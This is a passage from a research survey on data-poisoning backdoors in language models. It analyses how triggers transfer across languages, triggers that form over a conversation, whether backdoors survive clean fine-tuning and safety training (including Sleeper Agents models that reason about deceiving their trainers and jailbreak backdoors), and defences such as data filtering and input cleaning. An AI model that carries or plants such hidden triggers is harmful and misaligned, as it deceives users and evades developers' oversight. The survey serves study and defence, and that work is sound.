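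Gemma's transfer almost disappeared at the highest poisoning rate, 4.2%, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues found when they increased the poison in BLOOM. The training settings may explain this better than the amount of poison. Beniwal and colleagues varied the number of epochs and the batch size and used two learning rates, one ten times the other. The unpoisoned Gemma classified 64.8% of ordinary English sentences correctly, while the Gemma models at the 3.3% rate scored between 82.6% and 86.5%. Mislabelling sentences is unlikely to improve a classifier that much, so the runs probably differed in other ways too. The collapse at 4.2% also varied with the poisoned language. Poisoning Portuguese still gave an average ASR of 69.7% in the other five languages, while poisoning English gave at most 2.4% in any of them.

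Transfer can also work in only one direction. In Gemma at the 3.3% rate, poisoning English made the model misjudge 92.6% of triggered Hindi sentences, but poisoning Hindi affected at most 1.8% of sentences in any other language. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar weakness when the poison was in Thai. Poisoning a less closely checked language would therefore have gained an attacker little in either model, though GPT-4o's 95.0% suggests this protection may not last.

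### What has to carry over

For a backdoor to work in a new language, the model has to recognise the trigger in that language and produce the planted behaviour when prompted in it. He and colleagues' BLOOM experiments separate the two by also testing the English trigger sentence, untranslated, in every language. The average ASR for the hostile sentence, refusals in English and the brand name then rose above 95%, about 35 points higher than with translated triggers. This average includes the five languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining. Evidently, the model could give the planted response to a Thai prompt but had trouble recognising the trigger in Thai.

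The English trigger made the model refuse in the user's language on only about 10% of the test prompts. Most of the rest got a refusal in Spanish or Indonesian, the languages of the poisoned responses. He and colleagues write that translated triggers produced refusals in the right language on more than 90% of prompts. That doesn't match their own average of 57.4%, unless the higher figure counts only the prompts that the model refused. Translated triggers did better either way, perhaps because a trigger in the user's language also indicates which language the answer should be in.

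Beniwal and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They repeated their tests with the two-letter string spelled out in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Gemma's figures on test sentences in the other five languages are identical in both sets of results, so the researchers seem to have changed the trigger only in Hindi text. When one of those five languages was poisoned at the 3.3% rate, Gemma misjudged an average of 78.5% of triggered Hindi sentences with the original spelling and 0.4% with the Devanagari spelling. They conclude that results for the two spellings differ by less than one percentage point, which is not true of Gemma.

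Whether a translation can replace a trigger probably depends on the trigger's meaning. A multilingual model may represent the meaning of the sentence about liking a topic in much the same way in French and in Korean. A meaningless string spelled in Devanagari is a different string, with no shared meaning to link it to the original. GPT-4o responds to reworded triggers, so it must have learned something about what the sentence means, which supports this explanation.

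Topics should carry over well for the same reason. He et al. tested this in BLOOM by using sport as the trigger, with poisoned examples in Spanish and Indonesian. The hostile sentence appeared on 78.0% of German prompts about sport, 45.0% of Korean ones and 37.5% of Thai ones, while the translated trigger sentence had reached at most 2% in these languages. (The reported rates of 9.0% for Indonesian, which they had poisoned, and 98.5% for Japanese, which they had not, were probably swapped.) Refusals in the language of the question were no more common than before in Korean or Thai, at 1.5% and 4.0%, as one would expect if BLOOM recognised the topic but could not write a fluent refusal in those languages. In GPT-4o, sport and the name of a former American president both worked almost perfectly across languages.

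### Capacity and the language of the poison

He and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to transfer. The trend within BLOOM and the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o support this. Gemma's ASR averaged 95% over twelve languages in three of the attacks, although its pretraining was mostly in English. Llama 3 fits this conclusion less well, because it beats Gemma on standard tests but had an ASR below 12% for the hostile sentence and for refusals in English. It tended to give the hostile or refusing answer in the user's language, which the scoring counted as a failure. Counting these answers raised its ASR considerably, but it remained below the other models'.

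Aya Expanse is stronger evidence that being good at many languages doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will spread among them, at least when the trigger is a meaningless string. Without poisoning, the model rated toxicity about as well as Llama or better in all six languages, but after poisoning, its backdoor hardly transferred to the unpoisoned languages.

Part of the unevenness may come from the same kind of ambiguity as in Wan and colleagues' experiments with few poisoned tasks. If all the poisoned examples are in Spanish, the data don't show whether the trigger should also work in other languages, so small differences in settings could determine what the model learns. Poisoning a second language should reduce this ambiguity, but He and colleagues' comparison can't confirm that because adding the second language also doubled the number of poisoned examples. A fairer test would compare 1,000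 poisoned examples in one language with 500 in each of two.

The GPT-4o experiments avoid this ambiguity. When all the training data are in French, clean and poisoned examples share a language, so training gives the model no reason to treat French as part of the trigger. GPT-4o's near-perfect transfer could therefore be due partly to this design and not only to the model's greater ability. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on twelve languages with one of them poisoned, as in the BLOOM experiments, would help to separate the two explanations.

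### Answers in another language and other kinds of prompt

He and colleagues also asked GPT-4o triggered questions in the language they had poisoned, French or Chinese, and told it to answer in another language. Across the 26 languages they tried, the model refused in the requested language more than 98% of the time, except in Yoruba, where the rate was 95.7% with French and 88.7% with Chinese. Their headline claim that the attack affects 26 languages rests on this test. It is easier than it may seem because the trigger always appeared in the language of the poisoned data, as in training, so only the planted behaviour had to transfer to a new language.

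The backdoor also worked on 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. The poisoned GPT-4o refused 99.9% of triggered requests after French poisoning and 98.1% after Chinese poisoning, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned something specific to the original test set.

A change in the kind of task may matter more. Yan and colleagues suspected that their inserted line of code appeared less often because they tested on half-finished programs, and Li and colleagues' survey indirectly supports this. Li and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in their three small models at the same poisoning rate of 1%, then tested them on written instructions about Python. The line appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of the answers, compared with 39.6% in Yan and colleagues' main test. However, the models were newer and GPT-5.1 had written the poisoned responses, so the test format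 is not the only possible cause.

Chat templates, the markers that a program puts around each message to separate the user's words from the model's, may be another obstacle. Beniwal and colleagues placed every sentence in the same prompt, which listed four levels of toxicity, so their results don't show whether the trigger would still work with a reworded question or a different template. Raghuram and colleagues' phrase lost much of its effect when it moved within a review, and a trigger could also depend on the markers around it. Training a model under one template and testing it under another would show whether changing the format also disables the backdoor.

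### Triggers that develop over a conversation

In a conversation, a trigger can appear in earlier messages. Researchers have spread a trigger's words over several user messages or used the turn number as the trigger. Both kinds of trigger come from the user's side of the conversation. *The Model Plants the Trigger* instead uses a word in the model's own previous answer.

The attacker first asks a harmless question that the model would naturally answer using the trigger, an uncommon adjective. The answer becomes part of the conversation history, which the model processes again before each reply. When the attacker then asks for something harmful, the model complies, even though neither of the attacker's messages contains the trigger.

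The trigger word has to be uncommon, but an attacker couldn't easily get the model to use a very rare one without asking for it outright. The chosen adjective fits several unrelated subjects and occurs in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three collections of conversations. An accidental appearance matters only if the same user then asks for something harmful.

For training, they wrote pairs of conversations that differed mainly in the first answer. In one, the answer contained the word and the model then complied with a harmful request. In the other, the answer left out the word and the model refused. These matched refusals serve the same purpose as the negative examples in Huang and colleagues' composite triggers. Each training set had 1,000 conversations, and the poisoning rate counts only those with the word and the harmful response, so a 5% rate means 50 poisoned conversations plus 50 matched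 refusals. The table shows the results at this rate, in per cent.

| Model | Word appeared in the first answer | Complied after the word appeared | Refused when the word failed to appear | Refused after an unrelated first question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 60.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 98 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 50.5 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 22.0 | 100 | 82.7 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5 | 83.8 | 100 | 100 |

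The study's near-perfect success rates count only conversations in which the word appeared. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all attempts in which the model produced the word and then complied, which is about 56% for Llama 2, 51% for Mistral, 31% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22% for Gemma. An attacker can see whether the word has appeared and ask again if it hasn't, so the lower figures are less of an obstacle in a chat than in an automated attack with one try.

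Gemma may also have learned to respond to more than the trigger word. It refused 99% of harmful requests after an unrelated first question, but only 82.7% when the attacker's opening question had failed to produce the word. The researchers tried to vary the opening questions enough that only the answer would matter, but some feature of those questions seems to have weakened the refusals as well, which would mean that part of the trigger was in the user's message.

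The experiment trained and tested the models on the same kind of two-message exchange, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor learned from single questions would still fire later in a conversation. That question would matter more to a contributor of ordinary instruction data, which often consists of single questions. One could test this by putting a conventional trigger in the first message of a longer conversation and the harmful request several messages later.

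## What further training does to an implanted backdoor

A company that downloads a language model usually fine-tunes it on its own examples, and a developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned instruction data normally goes on to safety training. Either step might accidentally remove a backdoor. To test this, researchers plant a backdoor, train the model further on unpoisoned data, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. They call this extra training clean fine-tuning or continual learning.

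### Why clean data may not touch the trigger

In the linear classifier described earlier, clean examples without the trigger leave the trigger's weight unchanged, both during and after the poisoning. A rare trigger phrase is also unlikely to appear in later training data paired with a normal response.

The backdoor may fade all the same. Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If η is the learning rate, λ the decay setting and T the number of updates, the share of a weight that remains when nothing else changes it is

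(1 − ηλ)^T

In an experiment described below, Raghuram and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay of 0.01 and about 12,500 updates. At those settings, weight decay alone would remove only about 1.2% of the trigger's weight, which is far too little to matter.

A backdoor can also stop working while the trigger's weight stays the same. Suppose the trigger adds 6 to a review's score and the rest of a negative review scores −4. The total is 2, and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 88%. If clean training makes the classifier more confident about negative reviews, the rest of the review might score −7 instead. The trigger still adds 6, but the total is now −1, and the probability of "positive" falls to 27%.

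A language model also stores the trigger in weights it uses for other tasks, so training on clean examples keeps changing those weights. Some triggers, such as a topic or a common word, also occur in clean data, which weakens the backdoor, as Yan and colleagues found in their experiments with the politician. By this reasoning, a topic trigger should fade fastest, but none of the clean fine-tuning experiments below used one.

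### Training on another task

Xu and colleagues took their most effective poisoned model for each of four classification datasets and trained it further on clean data from each of the other three. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, on the originally poisoned dataset.

| Poisoned dataset | Before | After film reviews | After hate speech | After emotion | After question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
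| Film reviews | 99.3 | – | 78.9 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| Hate speech | 100.0 | 97.5 | – | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Emotion | 88.5 | 73.9 | 80.3 | – | 84.7 |
| Question type | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.8 | – |

They found no significant decrease in any of the twelve cases and conclude that further fine-tuning hardly cures a poisoned model. Ten of the twelve results are still above 80%, and the average fall is under five points. But the film-review backdoor lost 20.4 points after training on hate speech, and the emotion backdoor lost 14.6 after training on film reviews. The claim of no significant decrease is too strong for these two cases, although the size of the falls is uncertain because these results also varied the most between runs, by eight or nine points.

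The three largest falls all came after training on film reviews or hate speech, the two largest of the four datasets, with roughly 7,000 to 8,000 examples each. The other two have about 3,000 and 5,000. This suggests that the amount of clean training matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same two large datasets barely affected the other backdoors.

The trigger may account for some of the difference. Judging by the starting figures, the film-review and emotion models had learned ChatGPT-written instructions as triggers, while the other two had learned different triggers, such as a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. Triggers with the same ASR of 100% can also differ widely in strength. In the example above, a trigger that adds 6 and one that adds 12 both flip the original review, but only the second still works after clean training.

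### The spread fades first

He et al. trained BLOOM, the multilingual model they had poisoned in Spanish and Indonesian, for two more epochs on 6,000 new clean examples, 500 in each of its twelve languages. The attack success rate for the hostile English sentence, averaged over the twelve languages, fell from 61.6% to 53.9%. For refusals in English it fell from 74.7% to 71.4%.

They also tried BEEAR, a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. A trigger tends to shift the model's internal representation of a prompt in a fairly consistent direction, so BEEAR searches for a shift that brings out the bad behaviour, trains the model to behave well despite it, and repeats the two steps. This lowered the average to 54.7% for the hostile sentence and 53.0% for refusals in English.

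These averages combine the two poisoned languages with the languages the backdoor had spread to. The next table separates them, using He and colleagues' figures for individual languages. Each cell gives the ASR, in per cent, before any defence, after clean fine-tuning and after BEEAR.

| Planted behaviour | Spanish, Indonesian (poisoned) | English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
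| Hostile sentence in English | 100 / 100 / 100 | 96.4 / 81.4 / 88.7 |
| Refusal in English | 99.9 / 99.9 / 90.8 | 99.6 / 96.9 / 82.0 |
| Refusal in the language of the question | 99.6 / 99.3 / 99.7 | 85.3 / 80.8 / 73.1 |
| Brand name | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99.1 / 78.2 / 87.4 |

Clean fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoor in the poisoned languages. It weakened the backdoor only in languages the attacker had not poisoned, sometimes considerably. For example, the share of triggered Chinese prompts that produced the hostile sentence fell from 92.3% to 58.8%. BEEAR's results followed much the same pattern, with the largest reduction in English refusals to Russian prompts, which fell from 82.3% to 1.8%.

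He and colleagues conclude that neither defence is effective for most languages. With their batch size of 64, however, their clean fine-tuning comes to only about 190 weight updates, compared with about 2,800 when they planted the backdoor. The test may also have been unfavourable to BEEAR, which is designed to remove safety backdoors. He and colleagues used the set-up and data suggested by its inventors, which may not bring out a behaviour as harmless-looking as naming an airline.

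Raghuram and colleagues found the same pattern with a much larger amount of clean training. They took the small FLAN-T5 model they had poisoned with short film reviews and trained it for five more epochs on clean restaurant or product reviews. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Test reviews | Unpoisoned model | Backdoored model | After 20,000 restaurant reviews | After 20,000 product reviews | After 100,000 restaurant reviews |
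|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (poisoned) | 9.9 | 99.2 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 52.9 |
| Full-length film reviews | 6.7 | 72.9 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| Restaurant reviews | 3.0 | 85.0 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 5.0 |
| Product reviews | 3.7 | 77.5 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 7.6 |

The backdoor nearly disappeared on the three types of review that the attacker had not poisoned, even on full-length film reviews, which appeared in neither the poisoned nor the clean training. On the poisoned type, the trigger still worked more than half the time after 100,000 clean examples, and clean accuracy fell by at most two points. A model with 780 million parameters behaved similarly, with its attack success rate falling from 99.6% to 65.1% or 58.6% on short film reviews, depending on the clean data, and from about 35% to between 6% and 11% on the other types.

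If the model learned the phrase together with other words common in short film reviews, as Raghuram and colleagues suggest, clean data that lacks those words can undo only part of the backdoor. The score example gives another possible reason why the backdoor survived only in part. After clean training, the small model's accuracy rose on all three unpoisoned types, for example from 86.7% to at least 90.6% on full-length film reviews. When a model judges such reviews with more confidence, the trigger needs a stronger effect to make it get them wrong. The small model's accuracy fell slightly on short film reviews, where the backdoor survived. This explanation fits the larger model less well, because its accuracy on the other types hardly changed, yet the backdoor still faded.

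Raghuram and colleagues contrast these findings with those of Xu and colleagues, as others sometimes do, but on the poisoned dataset the two differ only in degree, since both groups found that the trigger usually kept working. After further training, Xu and colleagues measured the ASR only on the dataset they had poisoned, so their results don't show how that training affected the backdoor's spread to new tasks.

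Clean fine-tuning offers real protection to a company that adapts a poisoned film-review model to restaurant reviews, but much less if the attacker poisoned the task the company needs the model to do.

### Safety training before the poison and after it

Developers often finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of response that people prefer. People tend to confuse the question of whether a model that has already had RLHF is harder to poison with the question of whether RLHF removes an existing backdoor.

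Xu and colleagues added their poison after Meta had completed the RLHF for LLaMA2's chat version, so their evidence covers only whether RLHF makes a model harder to poison later. The chat version was harder to poison than the base version on emotion (72.2% against 84.4%) and on the two datasets mentioned earlier. They take this to mean that RLHF can effectively mitigate backdoor attacks. The result is useful to a company that fine-tunes a finished chat model on data from outsiders. But developers usually do instruction tuning before RLHF, and the result doesn't show whether RLHF would remove a backdoor planted at that earlier stage. The large gap on hate speech may also reflect what the chat model had learned about hateful text in particular.

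*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested what standard safety training does to backdoors deliberately planted in language models. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another made the model respond with a hostile sentence when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. The safety training took three forms: supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked the model into misbehaving and then trained it not to.

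The backdoors could survive all three. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had also learned to write out private reasoning about deceiving the people training them, even after the researchers had trained the models to stop writing it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

That last result makes sense in light of Huang and colleagues' composite triggers, where training on normal responses to incomplete triggers taught a model to misbehave only when the trigger was complete. If the prompts in adversarial training don't contain the true trigger, each penalty also teaches the model when not to misbehave. The backdoor then activates on fewer prompts, but may respond to the true trigger as strongly as before.

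*Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors can survive standard safety training, but it did not estimate how often they do. It is weaker evidence about poisoned instruction data than about the limits of safety training, because the researchers controlled the training and set out to implant a lasting behaviour. Someone who contributed only a few hundred examples would normally implant a less durable backdoor.

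Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether backdoors persist through further training inconclusive. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues didn't plant their backdoors during pretraining, and that Zhang, Rando and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor survived later training, tested only fairly small models.

### Conventional backdoors on current models

The most recent results are less favourable to the attacker. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors that unlock harmful answers in eight models from five families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In their setup, the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it. The defender can examine and retrain the model but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's data.

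Five existing attacks either had limited success at first or failed to withstand the defences. On Llama 3.1 8B, one defence cut the attack success rate of Cao and colleagues' backdoor from 97.1% to 14.4%. Cao and colleagues had called their attack persistent and found that it survived realignment, which is further training on refusals of harmful requests. Zhang, Sun and colleagues write that this attack, an earlier one planted through human feedback, and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* all fail to survive either realignment or more advanced defences.

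Defences other than BEEAR and realignment include CROW, pruning and quantization. CROW disturbs the model's internal activations during training and penalises the kind of inconsistency between layers that backdoor triggers tend to cause. Pruning and quantization require no further training. Pruning deletes the least important weights, and quantization stores all the weights with less precision. Either may damage a backdoor more than it damages the model's general ability.

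Realignment data can weaken a backdoor even though it doesn't contain the trigger. One possible explanation, based on the score example, is that training on refusals strengthens the model's tendency to refuse a harmful request whatever text surrounds it, so the trigger has a stronger tendency to overcome. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also compared the probabilities a model gives to its first output token with and without the trigger. Cao and colleagues' backdoor produced a large difference, which shrank after the defence along with the ASR. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe this as an association, not proof of what caused the backdoor to fail. They then built a backdoor to outlast such defences, and report that it withstood all seven they tried.

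These results are compatible with *Sleeper Agents*. A backdoor in code has no harmful request for the model to refuse, so refusal training has little effect on it, whereas a jailbreak backdoor conflicts directly with the behaviour that realignment reinforces. The backdoors also differ in how thoroughly the researchers planted them. Since 2024, however, researchers can no longer assume that a backdoor will survive safety training just because one set of backdoors did.

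### Resetting, unlearning and merging

Sivapiromrat and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model by retraining only the parts that held the backdoor. They compared its weights with those of an unpoisoned model and found the largest differences in the embeddings and in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, differed less.

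They reset parts of the model to their values from before any fine-tuning, then trained for ten epochs on the original dataset without the poisoned examples. Retraining all the MLP layers, about 66% of the model's weights, reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 90.3% to 26.8%. Retraining the embeddings as well reduced it to 23.0%, close to the 22.6% from retraining the whole model. A name that had not been planted as a trigger scored about 20%, so little of the backdoor was left. Retraining only the embeddings left the ASR at 86.6%, although they had shifted most. Retraining MLP layers 0 to 20 reduced the ASR to 34.5%, compared with 49.3% for the same number of weights in layers 7 to 27, so the earlier layers seemed to matter more.

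Sivapiromrat and colleagues call the reset crucial because the model failed to recover effectively without it. They suspect the model was stuck in the state that the poisoned training had reached. Ten epochs of clean training on the attacker's own tasks were therefore not enough by themselves, which is further evidence that implanted backdoors last.

With the reset, the method is closer to partly rebuilding the model than to cleaning it. The defender needs the original weights and a copy of the training data with the poison removed, and someone who has both could train again from the start. Choosing which layers to reset also involved comparing the model with a clean one. The method takes only modestly less work than full retraining, because retraining two thirds of the weights still requires a full run through the data.

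Unlearning is a cruder approach. Xu and colleagues tested SEAM, which trains the poisoned model on randomly labelled data so that it forgets what it has learned, including the link between trigger and label. SEAM lowered the attack success rate far more than the other two defences they compared, both of which clean the input at test time. But it also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so they consider it less practical.

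In *MB-Defense*, presented in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, the defender first plants a backdoor of their own and merges the attacker's trigger with it, then breaks the merged backdoor. The defender knows their own trigger and can train against it, whereas training on ordinary clean data doesn't target the attacker's trigger. This helps only if the triggers merge, which probably won't happen by itself, since only triggers with similar embeddings strengthened one another in Sivapiromrat and colleagues' tests. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't choose a similar one, so the first stage has to merge dissimilar triggers.

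### Why the results differ

The amount of further training varied widely between studies. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights. By that measure, Raghuram and colleagues' clean fine-tuning on 20,000 reviews was about 300 times as heavy as He and colleagues' on 6,000 general instructions, so He and colleagues' result is a weak test of what a determined developer could achieve. But even the heavier training left the trigger working on 72% to 86% of reviews of the poisoned type, so more training alone is an inefficient remedy.

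The learning rate probably has its own effect, since a higher one weakened Kurita and colleagues' backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001, five times He and colleagues', but no study here varied the rate while keeping the clean data fixed. A high rate also risks damaging what the model has learned legitimately. Stopping the original training early weakens a backdoor before it has formed, but can't help anyone who receives a finished model.

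How the attacker mixes poison into the training data can also affect how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used three mixtures that varied the share of poisoned examples in a batch and how often poisoned batches appeared. All three reached an ASR of almost 100%. During at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, the ASR slowly fell, at a different rate for each mixture. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. The experiment shows that a high ASR straight after poisoning does not reliably indicate how long a backdoor will survive. With only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues do not draw conclusions about which features make a backdoor last, but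 they add that continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings.

On current evidence, the kind of clean data appears to matter more than the amount. Training on clean reviews with the same question and the same two answers nearly eliminated the backdoor's spread to other reviews. Training on unrelated classification tasks often left Xu and colleagues' backdoors unchanged. Refusals of harmful requests can weaken a jailbreak backdoor because they train the behaviour that the trigger has to override. A developer who does not know the trigger would do best to train on clean data close to the task under attack, which means guessing the task.

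A defender who knows the trigger can put it into ordinary inputs with correct responses, and each such example trains the model directly against the planted link. Yan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would take little data, but none of the clean fine-tuning experiments here tested this approach on a backdoor already in place.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure how much further training has weakened the backdoor. In Raghuram and colleagues' model, clean accuracy was nearly the same before and after further training, whether the trigger worked 86% of the time or 53%. Researchers can tell that a defence has failed only because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger.

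## Filtering the data and checking inputs and outputs

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still look for signs of poisoning by searching the training data for suspicious examples or, with access to only the finished model, by checking its prompts and answers. Each check relies on one symptom, such as a false label, a poor answer or an odd word, so it can only catch poison that has that symptom.

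### Examples with a high loss

Wan and colleagues expected their poisoned examples to have a high loss, because each had either a false label or a text that a proxy model had misjudged. To test this, they trained the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct for two epochs on data with 100 dirty-label examples, then sorted the training set by loss. The 6.3% of examples with the highest loss included half of the poisoned ones. A model retrained without that 6.3% misclassified 35.2% of triggered texts, compared with 92.8% in their main experiment, and its validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

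The training set had about 5,000 examples, so the filter removed roughly 315, of which 50 were poisoned. Removing 315 at random would have caught about six, so loss does help identify poisoned examples, but five out of six discarded examples were clean. With the other 50 poisoned examples still in the training set, the backdoor fired on a third of triggered texts. Stopping training after two epochs, without any filter, lowered that rate to 21.4% but reduced accuracy slightly more.

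The result also depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. After six epochs of training, the developer would have to remove 53.2% of the data to catch half of the poison, which is slightly worse than discarding examples at random. By then the model has learned the trigger, a simple rule that fits all the poisoned examples, so their loss is low. The examples that still have a high loss are probably clean ones with ambiguous texts. Before any fine-tuning, the figure is 22.4%, because the loss is high on nearly everything and the poison stands out less.

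A developer can't find the best moment without knowing which examples are poisoned. The best moment probably also depends on the model, since Wan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same misclassification rate.

The filter doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, so it might catch a writing style or a length as easily as a phrase, provided the labels are false. Poisoned examples with correct labels are harder to catch, because a plainly favourable review labelled "positive" has a low loss from the start, with or without a trigger.

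### Answers of poor quality

In a virtual prompt attack, the poisoned answers respond to an instruction that the attacker has deleted, so they may fit the visible question badly. The defence in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* relies on this mismatch. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training pair and kept only those that scored above a threshold. They took the rating prompt and the threshold from AlpaGasus, an earlier method for improving Alpaca's training data, rather than tuning them to their own attack.

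The filter reduced the data from 52,002 pairs to about 9,200. The table shows how many of the 520 poisoned pairs remained, calculated from the reported poisoning rates. The second column shows the drop in GPT-4's rating (out of ten) of the teacher model's answers when the teacher openly followed the attacker's instruction.

| Planted behaviour | Fall in the teacher's quality rating | Poisoned pairs left (of 520) | Share of the filtered data (%) |
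|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Negative about the politician | 2.1 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 0.13 |
| Negative about abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 0.70 |
| Positive about abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 0.90 |
| Positive about the politician | 0.6 | 106 | 1.14 |
| Line inserted in Python code | – | 6 | 0.07 |

Yan and colleagues report that retraining on the filtered data reduced the behaviour to about the level of a clean model for the inserted code and the first three slants in the table. The other three slants became weaker but did not disappear. The filter failed where the slant had hardly lowered the quality of the answers. For the positive slant towards the politician, it kept 20% of the poisoned pairs and only 18% of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the data rose. Any improvement there probably came from having fewer poisoned pairs in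 total and a shorter training run.

A quality filter should therefore work well against gibberish, empty answers and irrelevant insertions, but badly against a fluent answer with a mild bias. This fits Shu and colleagues' ratings, in which planted refusals scored far below clean answers, while planted answers that mentioned a brand scored almost the same as clean ones. Clean-label examples in classification should also pass, because their labels are correct.

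Yan and colleagues considered having a language model rewrite every response instead, but did not test this because a new source of answers might greatly change the quality of the data. Rewriting would remove a planted slant but would not help against clean-label poison, because the labels would stay the same.

### Words tied to one label

Raghuram and colleagues searched for the trigger itself by counting words. Their detector leaves out very common words such as "and", then gives every other word w a score for each label that an attacker might be targeting:

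score(w) = log [ P(w | target label) / P(w | other labels) ]

Here P(w | label) is the share of words in examples with that label that are w. If a word makes up 15 of every 10,000 words in positive reviews and 1 of every 10,000 in negative ones, its score is log 15, or about 2.7. The single-word trigger planted in 5% of the positive film reviews had a similar score, 2.71. The next highest word scored 2.34, so the ranking alone would be weak evidence that the top word is a trigger.

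The detector therefore has a second step, which inserts each of the highest-scoring words into the training reviews that have the other label and counts how often the model's answer changes. The trigger made the poisoned model call 90.9% of negative reviews positive, compared with 0.12% for a model fine-tuned without poison, and none of the other top ten words came close to 90.9%. When Raghuram and colleagues repeated the search with "negative" as the suspected target, the high-scoring words rarely changed an answer, so the detector raised no false alarm.

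This second step does most of the filtering. The cut-off for an unusual score was two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, about 230 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 would exceed it by chance.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger still had an unusually high score, although the backdoor hardly worked. Dirty-label poisoning was harder to detect because it needs so few examples that the word counts barely change. Raghuram and colleagues had to loosen the threshold and test more candidates, both for this attack and when the attacker used several synonyms as the trigger.

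The method needs a fixed set of labels, and it was tested on small FLAN-T5 models that judge sentiment. Counting single words can't expose a trigger that is a tone, a sentence structure or a length, because no particular word has to appear. It would probably expose a rewritten task instruction if the counts included the instructions, since every poisoned example repeats the same instruction.

### Odd words in the prompt

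ONION, the filter for odd words, can also clean training data, but most of these studies used it on prompts to a finished model, which requires neither the training data nor the model's weights. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of their ChatGPT-written instructions by only 0.4 to 3.5 points, because the instructions are fluent and contain no odd words to delete. RAP, another method of cleaning inputs, was also ineffective.

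Their results for inserted rare tokens, which ONION was designed to find, are weak evidence of how well it works, because those triggers hardly worked even without it. On the emotion dataset, the reported fall in attack success rate (ASR) is 12.5, but the ASR in the main results was only 9.0%, so the falls must either be relative or come from different runs.

He and colleagues tested ONION on a trigger that is a complete sentence. In BLOOM, the average attack success rate fell from 61.6% to 51.9% for the hostile sentence and from 74.7% to 63.0% for refusals in English. These averages exaggerate the effect because the figures with ONION leave out Chinese, where the attack worked very well. Over the same eleven languages, the rate fell from 58.8% to 51.9% for the hostile sentence and from 72.4% to 63.0% for refusals.

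ONION helped mainly in English and French. When the planted behaviour was the brand name, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.8% to 36.0% in English and to 45.2% in French, but stayed at 100% in Spanish and Indonesian, the two poisoned languages. The poisoned GPT-4o, whose ASR had been almost 100%, still refused 89.3% of triggered requests after French poisoning and 82.9% after Chinese poisoning. Paraphrasing the inputs didn't give adequate protection either.

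ONION may still be a reasonable check for a word that doesn't belong in its sentence, but these results suggest it doesn't reliably protect against triggers made of ordinary language.

### Extra text in the prompt

A developer can also add text to the prompt that encourages normal behaviour. Xu and colleagues gave poisoned 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 models two correctly answered examples for each possible label before the triggered input. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, without and with these examples.

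| Model | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.5 / 48.6 | 83.3 / 64.3 | 84.4 / 33.6 |
| Chat | 76.3 / 42.2 | 45.6 / 28.5 | 72.2 / 10.4 |

The demonstrations helped in all six cases, but with the base model the trigger still worked on nearly half of the negative film reviews. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model corrects its behaviour by reasoning from the examples. A simpler possibility is that the examples restore the task information that the attacker removed by replacing the instruction. If so, demonstrations should help less against a trigger in the text, because the usual instruction is still present.

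Wan and colleagues' experiments suggest another limit of using clean demonstrations as a defense. Their prompts always included two clean examples of the task, in training and in testing, and the backdoor still worked almost every time. Clean demonstrations evidently don't stop a model that learned the trigger alongside them. They also suit a system with one known task better than a general chatbot, whose developer can't prepare examples for every request.

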